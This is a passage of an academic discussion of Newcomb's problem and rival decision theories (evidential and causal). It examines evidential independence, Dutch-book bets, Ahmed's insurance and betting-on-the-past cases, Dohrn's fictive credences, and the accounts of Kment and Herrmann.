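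She breaks the rule again after she chooses. Suppose she takes one box. While she was deliberating, her credence in the million given that she takes one box was 0.5, so learning that she has taken one box should leave her credence at 0.5, but it rises to 0.99.

An agent can have good reason to lose confidence in something and then regain it. She might hear that the predictor had been cheating, and hear an hour later that this was only a rumour. But when she sets the correlation aside to deliberate and accepts it again after choosing, she has learned nothing about the predictor at either point. The timing is also suspicious, because she sets the correlation aside only while it could affect which boxes she takes, which is exactly when EDT would use it to recommend taking one box.

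A defender might say that the agent's opinions are unsettled while she deliberates, like those of a detective still working out what new evidence means. That could explain why she has no credence that the million is in the box conditional on either option. But evidential independence requires her to have both conditional credences, and requires them to be equal.

### Bets that lose whichever option she takes

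A bookmaker can take advantage of these changes without knowing anything the agent doesn't. He uses two tickets, each of which pays $1 if the million is in the opaque box. The first counts only if she takes one box, and the second only if she takes both. If a ticket doesn't count, he cancels all trades in it and refunds the money.

Before she deliberates, he offers to sell her the first ticket for $0.98. She thinks it is worth $0.99, so she buys it. He also offers her $0.02 for the second ticket, which she thinks is worth $0.01, so she sells it to him. While she is deliberating, he offers to reverse both trades at $0.50. This is now exactly what she thinks each ticket is worth, so she has no objection. (If she needs an incentive, he can improve each price by a cent.) Her trades then come to:

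| | First ticket | Second ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | −$0.98 + $0.50 | cancelled | −$0.48 |
| She takes both boxes | cancelled | $0.02 − $0.50 | −$0.48 |

She loses 48 cents whatever she does. Whether the million is there makes no difference, because she has bought and sold the same tickets. She thought each trade was fair or better when she made it.

Ahmed gives his own argument in section 8.3, based on a problem he calls Psycho-Insurance. An agent first decides whether to press a button. Pressing it loses her $1 if a predictor predicted that she would press it, and wins her $1 if he predicted that she wouldn't. She then decides, before learning what he predicted, whether to bet that he was right. The bet wins $0.50 if he was and loses $1.50 if he wasn't. He is right at least 75% of the time.

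| | Pressing predicted | Not pressing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time, and an agent who accepts the Ramsey Thesis has a credence of 0.5 in each prediction while she decides whether to press the button. She thinks he has an even chance of being right about her, so she values the bet at 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.50. Once she has acted, she goes back to trusting his record and values the bet at 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $1.50 = $0.10. She therefore accepts a bet she would have paid to avoid a moment earlier. She could have foreseen this, since she will want the bet whether or not she presses the button.

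Whatever the predictor foresaw, each pair of choices that includes the bet pays less than some pair without it. Pressing and then betting pays 50 cents less than doing nothing, and betting without pressing pays 50 cents less than pressing without betting.

The ticket example is more damaging to evidential independence, because the agent always ends up poorer than if she had refused to trade. In Ahmed's Psycho-Insurance, she is certain to lose money only if she presses the button. If she doesn't press, she will probably win 50 cents, and the only complaint is that another pair of choices would have paid more. But Psycho-Insurance applies to more theories. A follower of CDT also ignores the correlation when she decides about the button and relies on it when she decides about the bet, although her conditional credences never change.

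According to Weirich, a follower of CDT foresees that she will bet, and so doesn't press. With these payoffs, that claim is correct if her credence that pressing was predicted is below one half. If it is higher, she follows CDT by pressing, and is certain to lose 50 cents.

A follower of EDT would also bet without pressing, since this has an expected value of $0.10, while doing nothing is worth $0 and pressing without betting is worth −$0.60. So the problem doesn't show that EDT earns more, but it is meant to show that CDT falls short of a standard its own defenders use. They recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because this pays more whatever the predictor did, and here another pair of choices would have paid more whatever the predictor did. Ahmed accepts that reasoning only when the agent's options aren't evidence about the prediction, so the problem doesn't count against him.

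### Whether the offers change her decision

Levi and Spohn objected to bets on an agent's own acts because she can win such a bet just by doing the act. But the tickets pay according to whether the million is there, which she can't affect. Taking both boxes would cancel the first ticket and so spare her a loss on it, but she would then lose the same amount on the second. Together, the tickets give her no reason to favour either option, so she faces the same choice as before.

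A more promising reply is that she will foresee the bookmaker's plan and refuse to trade. If she knows that she will sell the first ticket for $0.50, she shouldn't pay $0.98 for it. This saves her money, but only because she plans around her later credences as though they were mistakes. Suppose somebody gives her the first ticket for free. It is worth $0.99 to her if she takes one box, but she expects to sell it for $0.50 while she deliberates. She should then be willing to pay up to $0.49, refundable if she takes both boxes, to have someone lock the ticket away until she has chosen. People make arrangements like this for times when they expect to be drunk, and it would be odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend them for times when someone is thinking carefully about what to do.

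However, the loss doesn't by itself prove that she is irrational. A bookmaker could make the same profit by trading with two people who disagree about the million, and both of them might be reasonable. But she disagrees with herself, without any new evidence, and that needs explaining. The tickets measure this disagreement in money but give no further reason to think it mistaken. If a defender could justify the change in her credences, the loss would result from her holding two reasonable opinions at different times.

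### Two questions with different answers

The best available defense of the change is that agents and observers are doing different things. In *The practical arrow*, Price draws this distinction more sharply than Ismael does. Differences in viewpoint are often harmless. Two people facing each other across a table can disagree about whether the salt is left of the pepper, and both be right.

Price's test with a random device suggests how something similar could be true of the agent and her friend. The friend asks how often the million is there when people like the agent take one box, and the answer is 99% of the time. The agent asks how often it would be there if a random device had assigned her to take one box, and the answer might be 50%. These answers don't conflict, and the agent and her friend can each accept both.

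But the tickets' payouts depend on what is in the box when she makes her own choice, not on a random device, so $0.99 is the right price for the first ticket even while she is deliberating. If she recognises this, she will refuse to sell for $0.50 and the bookmaker will get nothing. She will also agree with her friend, and her credences won't change when she starts and stops deliberating.

But an agent like this doesn't satisfy evidential independence. Her credence in the million given that she takes one box is 0.99 throughout, and EDT recommends one box if she uses it. For EDT to recommend both boxes, she has to put the figure for the random device into its formula, and she then needs a reason to calculate with a number that isn't her credence. The appeal to different viewpoints protects her from all of these objections only if she gives up the Ramsey Thesis as a claim about what she believes.

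### Independence as a way of calculating

Dohrn accepts this consequence and tries to justify it. He proposes that in some decisions an agent should use "fictive" credences in place of her real ones. These must be the same for every option, and she uses them only for that decision, keeping her real credences for other decisions and for forming beliefs. Dohrn rejects the idea that a deliberating agent must regard her choice as free, and his proposal doesn't rely on it.

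Some facts matter to the agent and are correlated with her options, though she can't influence them. Dohrn asks her to suppose first that such a fact obtains and then that it doesn't. If the million is in the opaque box, EDT underrates taking both boxes, because it treats the million as probably missing if she takes both. If the box is empty, EDT overrates taking one. She knows that she would make one of these errors, but not which. The contents of the opaque box would seem to differ between the two options, though she knows that they don't.

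He works through Coco's case in numbers. A migraine is worth −100 to Coco and the chocolate is worth 1. His real credence that he is in the pre-migraine state is 0.9 if he eats the chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't. Dohrn's default is to replace both figures with their average:

| | Eat | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Real credences (0.9 and 0.2) | −89 | −20 |
| Fictive credences (0.55 for both) | −54 | −55 |

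In Newcomb's problem, averaging 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. The agent takes both boxes and can then say that the opaque one is probably empty. She never believed the fictive figures, so she does not disagree with her friend, and her beliefs do not change when she stops deliberating.

Whether the bookmaker can still profit depends on how he makes his offers. If he asks about the tickets separately, she uses her real credences and refuses to sell the first for $0.50. But Dohrn says someone who performs two actions at once should average her credences over all the combinations. Suppose the bookmaker offers $0.51 for the first ticket and asks $0.49 for the second, and she has to answer him and choose her boxes in a single decision. She takes one box in half of the combinations and both boxes in the other half, so the average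 is again 0.5. She accepts both offers and loses 47 cents whatever she does. To prevent this, Dohrn would need a rule for treating the tickets separately from the boxes even when the agent decides about them together.

His default can also override evidence in cases where the shared credence matters. Dohrn's main target is a case by Andy Egan in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without them, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. Dohrn assigns killing the psychopaths a value of 20 if Paul survives and −100 if he dies. If s is the shared credence that Paul is a psychopath, pressing is worth 20 − 120s more than not pressing, so he should press only if s is below one sixth.

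Suppose Paul's real credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.04 if he doesn't, and he is almost sure that he won't press. His overall credence is then about 0.05, which would favour pressing. The equally weighted average of the two credences is 0.47, which would favour not pressing. Most people would agree that Paul shouldn't press, and Dohrn wants that result. (In Dohrn's own example the overall credence is 0.25, which would already favour not pressing, so the two methods disagree only if that figure is lower.) But Dohrn gets the higher number by giving equal weight to an option that Paul is almost certain not to take. He also allows other ways of choosing the number, and suggests that Paul might go higher still because so much is at stake, so the evidence no longer determines how much risk Paul should think he is running.

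A follower of EDT can also question the reason for using fictive credences at all, because she can deny that her calculation misleads her. She never supposed that her choice would alter what is in the box. She compared what she should expect if she turns out to take one box with what she should expect if she takes both, and only one of these will happen. The difference looks like an error only to someone who accepts the principle behind CDT that facts an agent can't influence should count equally for every option. Dohrn admits that he is borrowing an aspect of CDT, although he thinks purely epistemic considerations can support it. His proposal answers the charge that the agent throws away evidence in forming her beliefs, but it doesn't give anyone who rejects CDT a separate reason to take both boxes.

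### Causal decision theory without the assumption

Anyone who already accepts CDT can avoid this detour. As Weirich points out, CDT is not committed to the Ramsey Thesis. Its formula places no restriction on P(K|A), so an agent who follows it can have the same conditional credences as her friend and keep them throughout.

She also keeps the first ticket if the bookmaker offers $0.50 for it as a separate trade. He has a better chance if he makes her decide about the tickets and the boxes together while her credence in the million is still 0.5, because CDT values every combination using that figure. But once she is confident that she will take both boxes, her credence in the million falls to about 0.01, and she won't pay $0.49 for the second ticket. An agent who believes in evidential independence can't protect herself this way, because she doesn't treat her inclination to take both boxes as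 evidence about the million.

This leaves Ahmed's charge that a follower of CDT makes choices that don't fit together. Besides Psycho-Insurance, he gives a similar problem, Newcomb-Insurance, in the previous chapter. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take one box. The agent chooses, and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

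| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once she has chosen, she trusts the predictor and bets that he was right. If she took both boxes, she is certain to end up with $25, whereas taking one box and betting against him would certainly have given her $75. According to Ahmed, causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes in the original problem with the principle that an option is irrational if the agent knows that a particular alternative would have left her better off. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates it for sequences.

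Schwarz, in the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the principle for single choices rests on the idea that an agent should make the best of her situation. At any moment she controls only her present act, so she should treat her later acts much as she would treat someone else's. Two people who both confess in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent choosing boxes can't also settle how she will bet. Weirich similarly distinguishes an agent's direct control over her present options from her indirect control over a sequence.

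Schwarz accepts that this has a drawback. Suppose the agent can also toss a coin to decide between one box and two, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. Under the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the best plan would be to toss the coin and then bet that the predictor was wrong. But if the agent makes the two choices separately, then under that version she should take one box and bet that the predictor was right. Schwarz describes the first plan as one that the agent could rationally choose but could not rationally carry out.

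I think the appeal to control is the right answer to Ahmed's principle about sequences, though it doesn't remove everything odd about CDT's advice. If the agent in Psycho-Insurance could also pay to cancel the later bet while deciding about the button, she would control whether the bet goes ahead. CDT would then value the cancellation at 50 cents, whatever her credence that pressing was predicted, even though she knows she will think the bet worth taking when the time comes. A follower of EDT wouldn't pay to cancel the bet, but in Newcomb's problem she would pay to avoid seeing into the opaque box, because she would take both boxes after seeing inside. Under each theory, an agent will sometimes pay to prevent herself from making a choice that the theory would later recommend, so this kind of inconsistency over time isn't enough to favour EDT.

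## Choices the agent believes were predicted or determined

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. This argument is persuasive partly because the predictor might be wrong, so either choice could occur with either prediction. But an agent who believes that earlier facts completely settle her choice thinks those facts rule out every option except the one she will take. Some philosophers conclude that she has no decision to make. Others think she does, but that her belief affects which option she should choose.

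### Jeffrey's claim that Newcomb problems are not decisions

Richard Jeffrey tried for years to show that EDT can handle Newcomb problems. In his chapter *Decision*, he describes them as problems in which people see their acts as "mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could", and he tries to resolve them by looking at how an agent's probabilities change. By 2004 he no longer thought they were decision problems. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes Jeffrey comparing them to "Escher's famous staircase", which seems to keep climbing but returns to where it started.

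Joyce's 2007 article on whether Newcomb problems are decisions describes Jeffrey's reasoning, which we can set out in four steps.

1. A person is making a decision only if she can see herself as choosing freely.
2. To see herself as choosing freely, she must be able to regard her choice as a cause of what happens.
3. Someone facing a Newcomb problem has so much evidence that her acts are correlated with existing facts that she can't regard her choice in this way.
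4. So she isn't making a decision.

If this is right, EDT's advice to take one box isn't bad advice about a decision, and the theory loses its best-known counterexample.

Joyce rejects the third step because he thinks it overlooks the close tie between an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do and the immediate causes of her doing it. Her evidential autonomy lets her believe that her act depends on her decision, however good the earlier evidence about what she would do. So she is making a free choice, and EDT can still be faulted for its advice.

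The reply seems right about the agent's act. It is also hard to see why the correlation should stop her from regarding her choice as a cause of what she gets. She is sure that taking the transparent box will make her $1,000 richer. She can't cause the million, but people often make decisions knowing that they can't cause something they want, as when someone who wants good weather decides whether to take an umbrella.

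Even if a very strong correlation did prevent a decision, EDT would still face Newcomb problems with weak correlations. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends taking one box even when the predictor is right only 51% of the time, and such a predictor would hardly make anyone feel less free. Jeffrey would have to say that even this weak correlation stops a person from deciding, or accept that some Newcomb problems are decisions.

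Slezak reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He calls Newcomb's problem a pseudo-problem with no right answer. To find her best move, the agent must consider what the predictor did, but his prediction is a copy of the decision she is trying to make, so she is in effect playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against herself. Slezak thinks philosophers miss this because they look for a realistic way for the predictor to succeed, usually an earlier brain state that causes both the prediction and the choice. In his view, the only relevant brain state is the decision itself, which comes too late for the predictor to see. If the predictor scans an earlier state, the agent might still decide differently and outwit him, which the story rules out.

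But an earlier state can be excellent evidence of a decision without being the decision. If determinism is true, yesterday's state of the world determines today's decision, and it could also have caused a correct prediction. Slezak's predictor is right only 95% of the time, which requires a weaker link between the earlier state and the decision. Circular reasoning also doesn't show that there is nothing to decide. A footballer taking a penalty has to think about where the goalkeeper expects her to shoot, which depends on where she is likely to shoot, but she still has to choose a direction.

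The reply "this is not a decision" is relevant to whether EDT has a counterexample, since a theory of decisions can't be wrong about something that isn't one. But it doesn't help the person in front of the boxes, as we saw with Stern's notion of a genuine choice. Her thinking will still affect what she does. Anyone who says she isn't deciding needs to identify what is missing and explain why its absence makes advice pointless.

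### Betting on the Past

One of Ahmed's cases creates a similar problem without a predictor. Alice is highly confident that her choices are free and also that the past determines them. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take bet two. Suppose for now that she is certain of determinism. P is then true if she takes bet two and false if she takes bet one, so two of the four combinations are impossible:

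| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet one | $10 (impossible) | −$1 |
| Bet two | $1 | −$10 (impossible) |

EDT values bet one at −$1 and bet two at $1, so it recommends bet two. For CDT, let p be her credence in P, which concerns the past and so is beyond her influence. Then

U(bet one) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(bet two) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet one is $9 better whatever the value of p, so CDT recommends it. But Alice knows that she will lose $1 if she takes bet one and win $1 if she takes bet two. Ahmed thinks she clearly should take bet two. Kment agrees in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, because taking bet one is like betting that you aren't making that very bet.

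She doesn't have to be certain of determinism for EDT to give this advice. Let d be her credence that the past determines her choice, and suppose it is the same whichever bet she takes. Bet one always loses $1, because P can't be true if she takes it. Bet two wins $1 if her choice is determined and loses $10 if it isn't, so its expected value is 11d − 10. This is more than bet one's −1 when d is above 9/11, or about 0.82.

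The five assumptions about freedom have different consequences for Alice:

| Assumption | Credence in P | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Between 0 and 1 | Bet two | Bet one |
| No act credences | None | Bet two, if conditional credences are basic | Bet one |
| Indeterminacy | 0 | Bet one | Bet one |
| Causal exogeneity | 0 | Bet one | Bet one |
| Evidential independence | The same given either bet | Bet one | Bet one |

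Alice can satisfy openness while believing in determinism, since she needn't know which bet the past has determined she will take. If she has no credences about which bet she will take, she has no credence in P, because P is true exactly when she takes bet two. She can still see that bet one pays $9 more than bet two whether or not P is true, and that she will lose $1 if she takes bet one.

If she assumes that nothing settles her choice, or that nothing causes it, then P must be false. She then loses $1 with bet one and $10 with bet two, so everyone should prefer bet one. But to assume this, she would have to give up or set aside her confident belief in determinism. If Kapitan is right that determinists can deliberate, deliberating gives her no reason to do so.

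Evidential independence also makes the rules agree, but Alice can't coherently accept it. Her credence in P is 0 given bet one and 1 given bet two. To make these equal, she would have to give some credence to a combination she is certain is impossible. In Newcomb's problem, an agent defending independence could claim that the predictor's record doesn't apply to her. Alice has no such record to question, because the correlation follows from determinism and the content of P.

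### What causal decision theorists can say about Alice

In his review of Ahmed's book, Weirich gives the standard defence of bet one. Taking it is a sign that P is false and that Alice will lose $1, but given that P is false, she would have lost more with bet two. Weirich compares the case to a Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor. EDT's defenders treat that problem as a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000, while causal decision theorists say that taking one box still gives up a sure $1,000.

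This defence relies on a claim about what would have happened if Alice had taken bet two. According to David Lewis's account of such claims, the past would have been almost exactly the same, and a small violation of the actual laws of nature would have led her to take it. P would still have been false, so she would have lost $10. Other philosophers think the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. In that case P would have been true and she would have won $1, so a version of CDT based on their account recommends bet two.

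Kment shows that the problem returns under a different account of these claims if we replace P with another proposition. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, lead from yesterday's actual state of the world to Alice taking bet two. If the laws would have been the same had she chosen differently, this proposition has the same truth value whichever bet she supposes she takes. Bet one then comes out $9 better again, although she is still certain to lose $1 by taking it.

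Alice's case is harder for CDT than the usual version of Newcomb's problem, as the friend who can see into the opaque box helps to show. Suppose a friend of Alice's knows whether P is true. If it is, he can tell her that bet one would pay $10, but he also knows that she is about to take bet two, because P implies it. Nobody in her position could follow his advice and collect the $10 unless determinism were false. By contrast, when Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred people who take both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. It seems reasonable for Alice to give no weight to a prize that she is certain she can't win, and a two-boxer who faces a fallible predictor can agree without changing her mind about the boxes. If the predictor is certain to be right, however, the two-boxer needs a further reason to treat the cases differently.

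Joyce's 2016 argument, as Kment reports it, defends bet one in another way. It concerns an agent who is highly confident in a deterministic law but allows that it might be false. If the law is true, the past and the laws permit the agent only one option, and Joyce says she isn't really facing a choice. She should therefore compare the bets only on the assumption that the law is false, which favours bet one. Stern's interventionist similarly ignored the possibility that she wasn't intervening.

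Kment objects that earlier facts could determine what Alice does by determining that she makes a genuine decision to do it. He also describes a bet to which Joyce's reasoning seems to apply. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If the agent's credence in determinism is 0.99 whichever bet she takes, betting on determinism is worth $990,000 to her and betting on indeterminism is worth about −$990,000. Yet if she ignores the possibility that determinism is true, she should bet on indeterminism, because she would then win $1 instead of nothing. This is a strong objection to ignoring a possibility just because the agent would have no choice if it were true.

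A third response, which Kment also discusses, is Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson's revision of CDT. They say an agent should ignore an outcome of an option if she is certain that getting it by taking that option would violate the laws. Alice can't win by taking bet one or lose by taking bet two, so she ignores both possibilities and takes bet two.

Kment argues that this rule is too narrow, using the example of a coin tossed yesterday. Alice thinks the chance that it landed heads was 0.4, and neither her choice nor P has any bearing on how it landed. Each bet pays $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses. Bet one wins if P is true or the coin landed heads, and bet two wins if P is true and the coin landed tails. She could now win or lose either bet without violating any law, so the revised rule ignores nothing. It values bet one at 0.6p + 0.4 and bet two at 0.6p, and recommends bet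 one. But Alice is certain that P is false if she takes bet one and true if she takes bet two. She therefore wins bet one only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4, and wins bet two if it landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6.

### A conflict between two kinds of bet

Adam Elga turned Ahmed's examples into a more general argument, which Fusco (2023) sets out and tries to answer in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Suppose an agent is very confident in a deterministic theory of physics, D. In the first problem, she wins a prize for raising her hand if D is true, and the same prize for keeping it down if D is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it.

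In the second problem, let H be the proposition that the past was in one of the states from which, according to D, she will raise her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This is a Newcomb problem in which the laws replace the predictor, and CDT is supposed to recommend keeping her hand down.

Elga proves that no single set of credences justifies both answers. Raising her hand in the first problem is justified only if D is more probable supposing she raises it than not-D is supposing she keeps it down. Let these probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so the probability of H supposing she raises it is at least 0.9. If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so the probability of H is at most 0.1. In the second problem, raising her hand is therefore worth at least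 $900,000, and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000.

The proof doesn't assume EDT. It allows the agent to suppose an act in whatever way CDT requires, as long as she still rules out combinations that contradict D. A causal decision theorist could reject that condition, but would then give weight to cases in which D is true and the agent does something inconsistent with D.

Fusco instead questions the assumption that the agent approaches both problems with the same credences. In Skyrms's model, her credences change as she deliberates. The two problems have different payoffs, so her credences can differ between them by the time she chooses. A follower of CDT might then raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second without contradicting herself.

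This reply to the proof is promising if the agent can have act credences while she deliberates. It doesn't help with Alice's original bets, because CDT values bet one at $9 more than bet two whatever her credence in P, and so recommends bet one at every stage of her deliberation.

### Kment's mixed rule

Kment draws a lesson about causation in decisions from both Newcomb's problem and Alice's bets. Many causal decision theorists tell agents to choose whatever is likely to cause good outcomes. Kment rejects this with a case in which pressing a button before 8 p.m. will make the world better the next morning, but someone else is certain to press another button shortly afterwards with the same result. Pressing the first button would cause the improvement, but nobody would gain anything by it. Kment thinks an agent should instead ask which option is best given the facts that her decision doesn't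 affect.

These facts include the past and the laws of nature. In Alice's case, one of them is that the laws rule out P if she takes bet one and guarantee P if she takes bet two. If she holds this fact fixed when she considers each bet, she loses $1 on bet one and wins $1 on bet two. CDT's calculation does not hold it fixed, because it uses the same credence in P for both bets.

If the unaffected facts leave every option open, the agent can ask what each would lead to given those facts. She doesn't know all of them, so she averages over the possibilities using her unconditional credences, as in CDT. But if the facts rule out an option, that question has no answer for it. Under CDT, she then considers a world where the facts are slightly different. Kment instead tells her to evaluate the option on the assumption that the facts allow it.

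The effect of this assumption depends on whether the facts settle her choice. If they do, they allow only the option she actually takes. Assuming that they allow one box is then the same as assuming that she takes one box, so she should use EDT. If they leave her choice open, assuming that they allow one box tells her nothing new, and she should use CDT. When she is unsure, the value of option A is

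w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A),

where V(A) is its value under EDT if the facts settle her choice, U(A) is its value under CDT if they don't, and w is her credence that they settle it, given that they allow A.

The weight w isn't simply her credence that the facts settle her choice. Suppose this credence is 0.5 and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. If the facts settle her choice, there is a 0.5 chance that they allow one box. If they don't, they certainly allow it. Given that they allow one box, her credence that they settle her choice is therefore 0.25/0.75, or one third. For Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time in either case, the rule gives:

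| Credence that the facts settle her choice | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,245 | $500,755 |
| 0.01 | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 0.5 | $663,333 | $337,667 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With these figures, she should take one box if her credence that the facts settle her choice is above about 0.2%. The rule therefore agrees with CDT when she is certain that her choice is undetermined, but a small doubt about this is enough to favour one box. The threshold is much higher for Alice, who should take bet two only if her credence in determinism is above 90%, assuming she too is equally inclined towards each option. The weights also depend on act credences, so Levi and Spohn would need another way to set the weights.

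Many people find a further consequence of the rule implausible. Suppose an agent is certain that the past gives one of her options a chance of 99.99%, though she doesn't know which. Her choice is still undetermined, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking two is worth $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past settles her choice completely, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is less surprising once we see its source. Assuming that the facts allow her to take one box gives her no evidence about the million while both options are open, but very strong evidence once she thinks the facts allow only one option.

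This explains the jump but doesn't make the advice easier to accept. In the lesion population where EDT and CDT disagreed, under the rule, an agent should smoke if she is certain her choice is undetermined and abstain if she is certain it is determined. Likewise, Nozick's son could be right to choose graduate school until a physicist convinced him of determinism, after which he would have to choose baseball because academic inclinations are a sign of the gene. If choosing a career in order to have had a different father is a mistake, it still seems to be one after he learns that the universe is deterministic.

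A causal decision theorist can use such cases to argue that Alice should take bet one. But the theorist could also accept that Alice should take bet two and reject Kment's general rule. Alice's bets are unusual because the payoffs depend on whether the past determined her choice, and because two of the combinations are impossible. By contrast, the lesion is only correlated with smoking, and some people without it smoke. The intuition that Alice should disregard impossible combinations doesn't by itself settle how she should weigh the possible ones.

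### Control as a pattern in the agent's credences

In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) asks how an agent could regard herself as both making decisions and being part of nature. He uses Jeffrey's framework, in which she can have credences about her own acts. But he thinks the framework is incomplete because Jeffrey stipulates which propositions are her options. Herrmann wants to use her credences and desires to identify what she takes to be under her control.

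His example is the titan Hyperion, who is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo. Hyperion might hear from a prophet that Apollo's sister Artemis will join the battle. He wants to fight if he hears nothing, but would rather not fight if Artemis is coming. If he controls whether he fights, his credence that he will fight should be 1 given that he hears nothing and 0 given that he hears about Artemis. If his credence stayed the same whatever he heard, he wouldn't be treating the fight as something his deliberation could affect.

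In general, an agent has complete control over a set of alternatives only if, for each one, she might learn something that would make it the most desirable and raise its probability to 1 (learning nothing may be enough). Also, whenever she learns something that makes an alternative the most desirable, its probability must become 1. Partial control, as when she tries to do something, requires only that learning the news make the best alternative more probable than it would be if the news were true but she might not have heard it. This comparison separates the effect of her response from whatever the news itself indicates.

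An agent can pass these tests even if determinism is true. In any one possible history of the world, Hyperion either fights or doesn't, and earlier facts may settle which. Herrmann treats control as a feature of the agent's uncertainty about which history is actual. Hyperion needs to believe that he fights in histories where fighting looks better to him and doesn't fight in histories where it looks worse. He doesn't need to believe that he could do either in the same history. His choice also doesn't need to be evidentially independent of the past, since what he will do can still be evidence about it.

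An agent who follows EDT in Newcomb's problem passes the test for complete control because her choice tracks what she finds desirable. She ordinarily takes one box, but she would take both if she learned that the transparent box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000. She passes even if she is certain that the past determines what she learns and how she responds, which is a reason to doubt Jeffrey's claim that she isn't deciding.

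An agent who follows CDT fails the same test if we measure desirability by V, as Jeffrey does. When she has no special information, taking one box has the higher V, but she is certain to take both. It would be absurd to conclude that two-boxers can't regard their choices as under their control. She passes if we use U instead, since she would leave the transparent box if someone offered her $5,000 to do so. So we apparently need to know which rule an agent should use to rank her options before we can tell whether her choices track her desires.

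More strangely, a one-boxer passes the test for partial control over what is in the opaque box. Suppose she might hear, before choosing, that any money in it is stolen and would send her to prison. If she heard this, she would want the box to be empty. Following EDT, she would then take both boxes, because doing so is a sign that it is empty, and her credence in the million would be 0.01 instead of 0.99. She passes because the million is probable when she wants it and improbable when she doesn't. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever she hears, so her credence in the million stays at 0.01 and she fails.

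Herrmann leaves open whether passing his tests is sufficient for control or only necessary. He mentions the Ramsey Thesis and causal probabilities as possible additions. Either could exclude control over the million, but the Ramsey Thesis would bring back evidential independence, and causal probabilities would bring back the causal notions Jeffrey wanted to avoid. If passing the tests is only necessary, then passing them gives a one-boxer no reason to think she controls the contents of the box.

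Alice's case makes this limitation clearer. Suppose she follows EDT and might hear that a friend will pay her $5 for taking bet one. If she hears this, she takes bet one and comes out $4 ahead. If she hears nothing, she takes bet two and wins $1. She therefore passes the test for control over her bet, even though she is certain of determinism. But she is also certain that P is true exactly when she takes bet two, so P always has the same probability and desirability for her as taking bet two. She therefore also passes the test for control over P, although P is about the past.

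Kment can avoid this result because he allows that a decision can causally affect one proposition but not another, even when both are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. He can say that Alice affects which bet she takes without affecting P. But this distinction relies on a notion of causal influence, and a test that uses only Alice's credences and desires cannot distinguish the two propositions.
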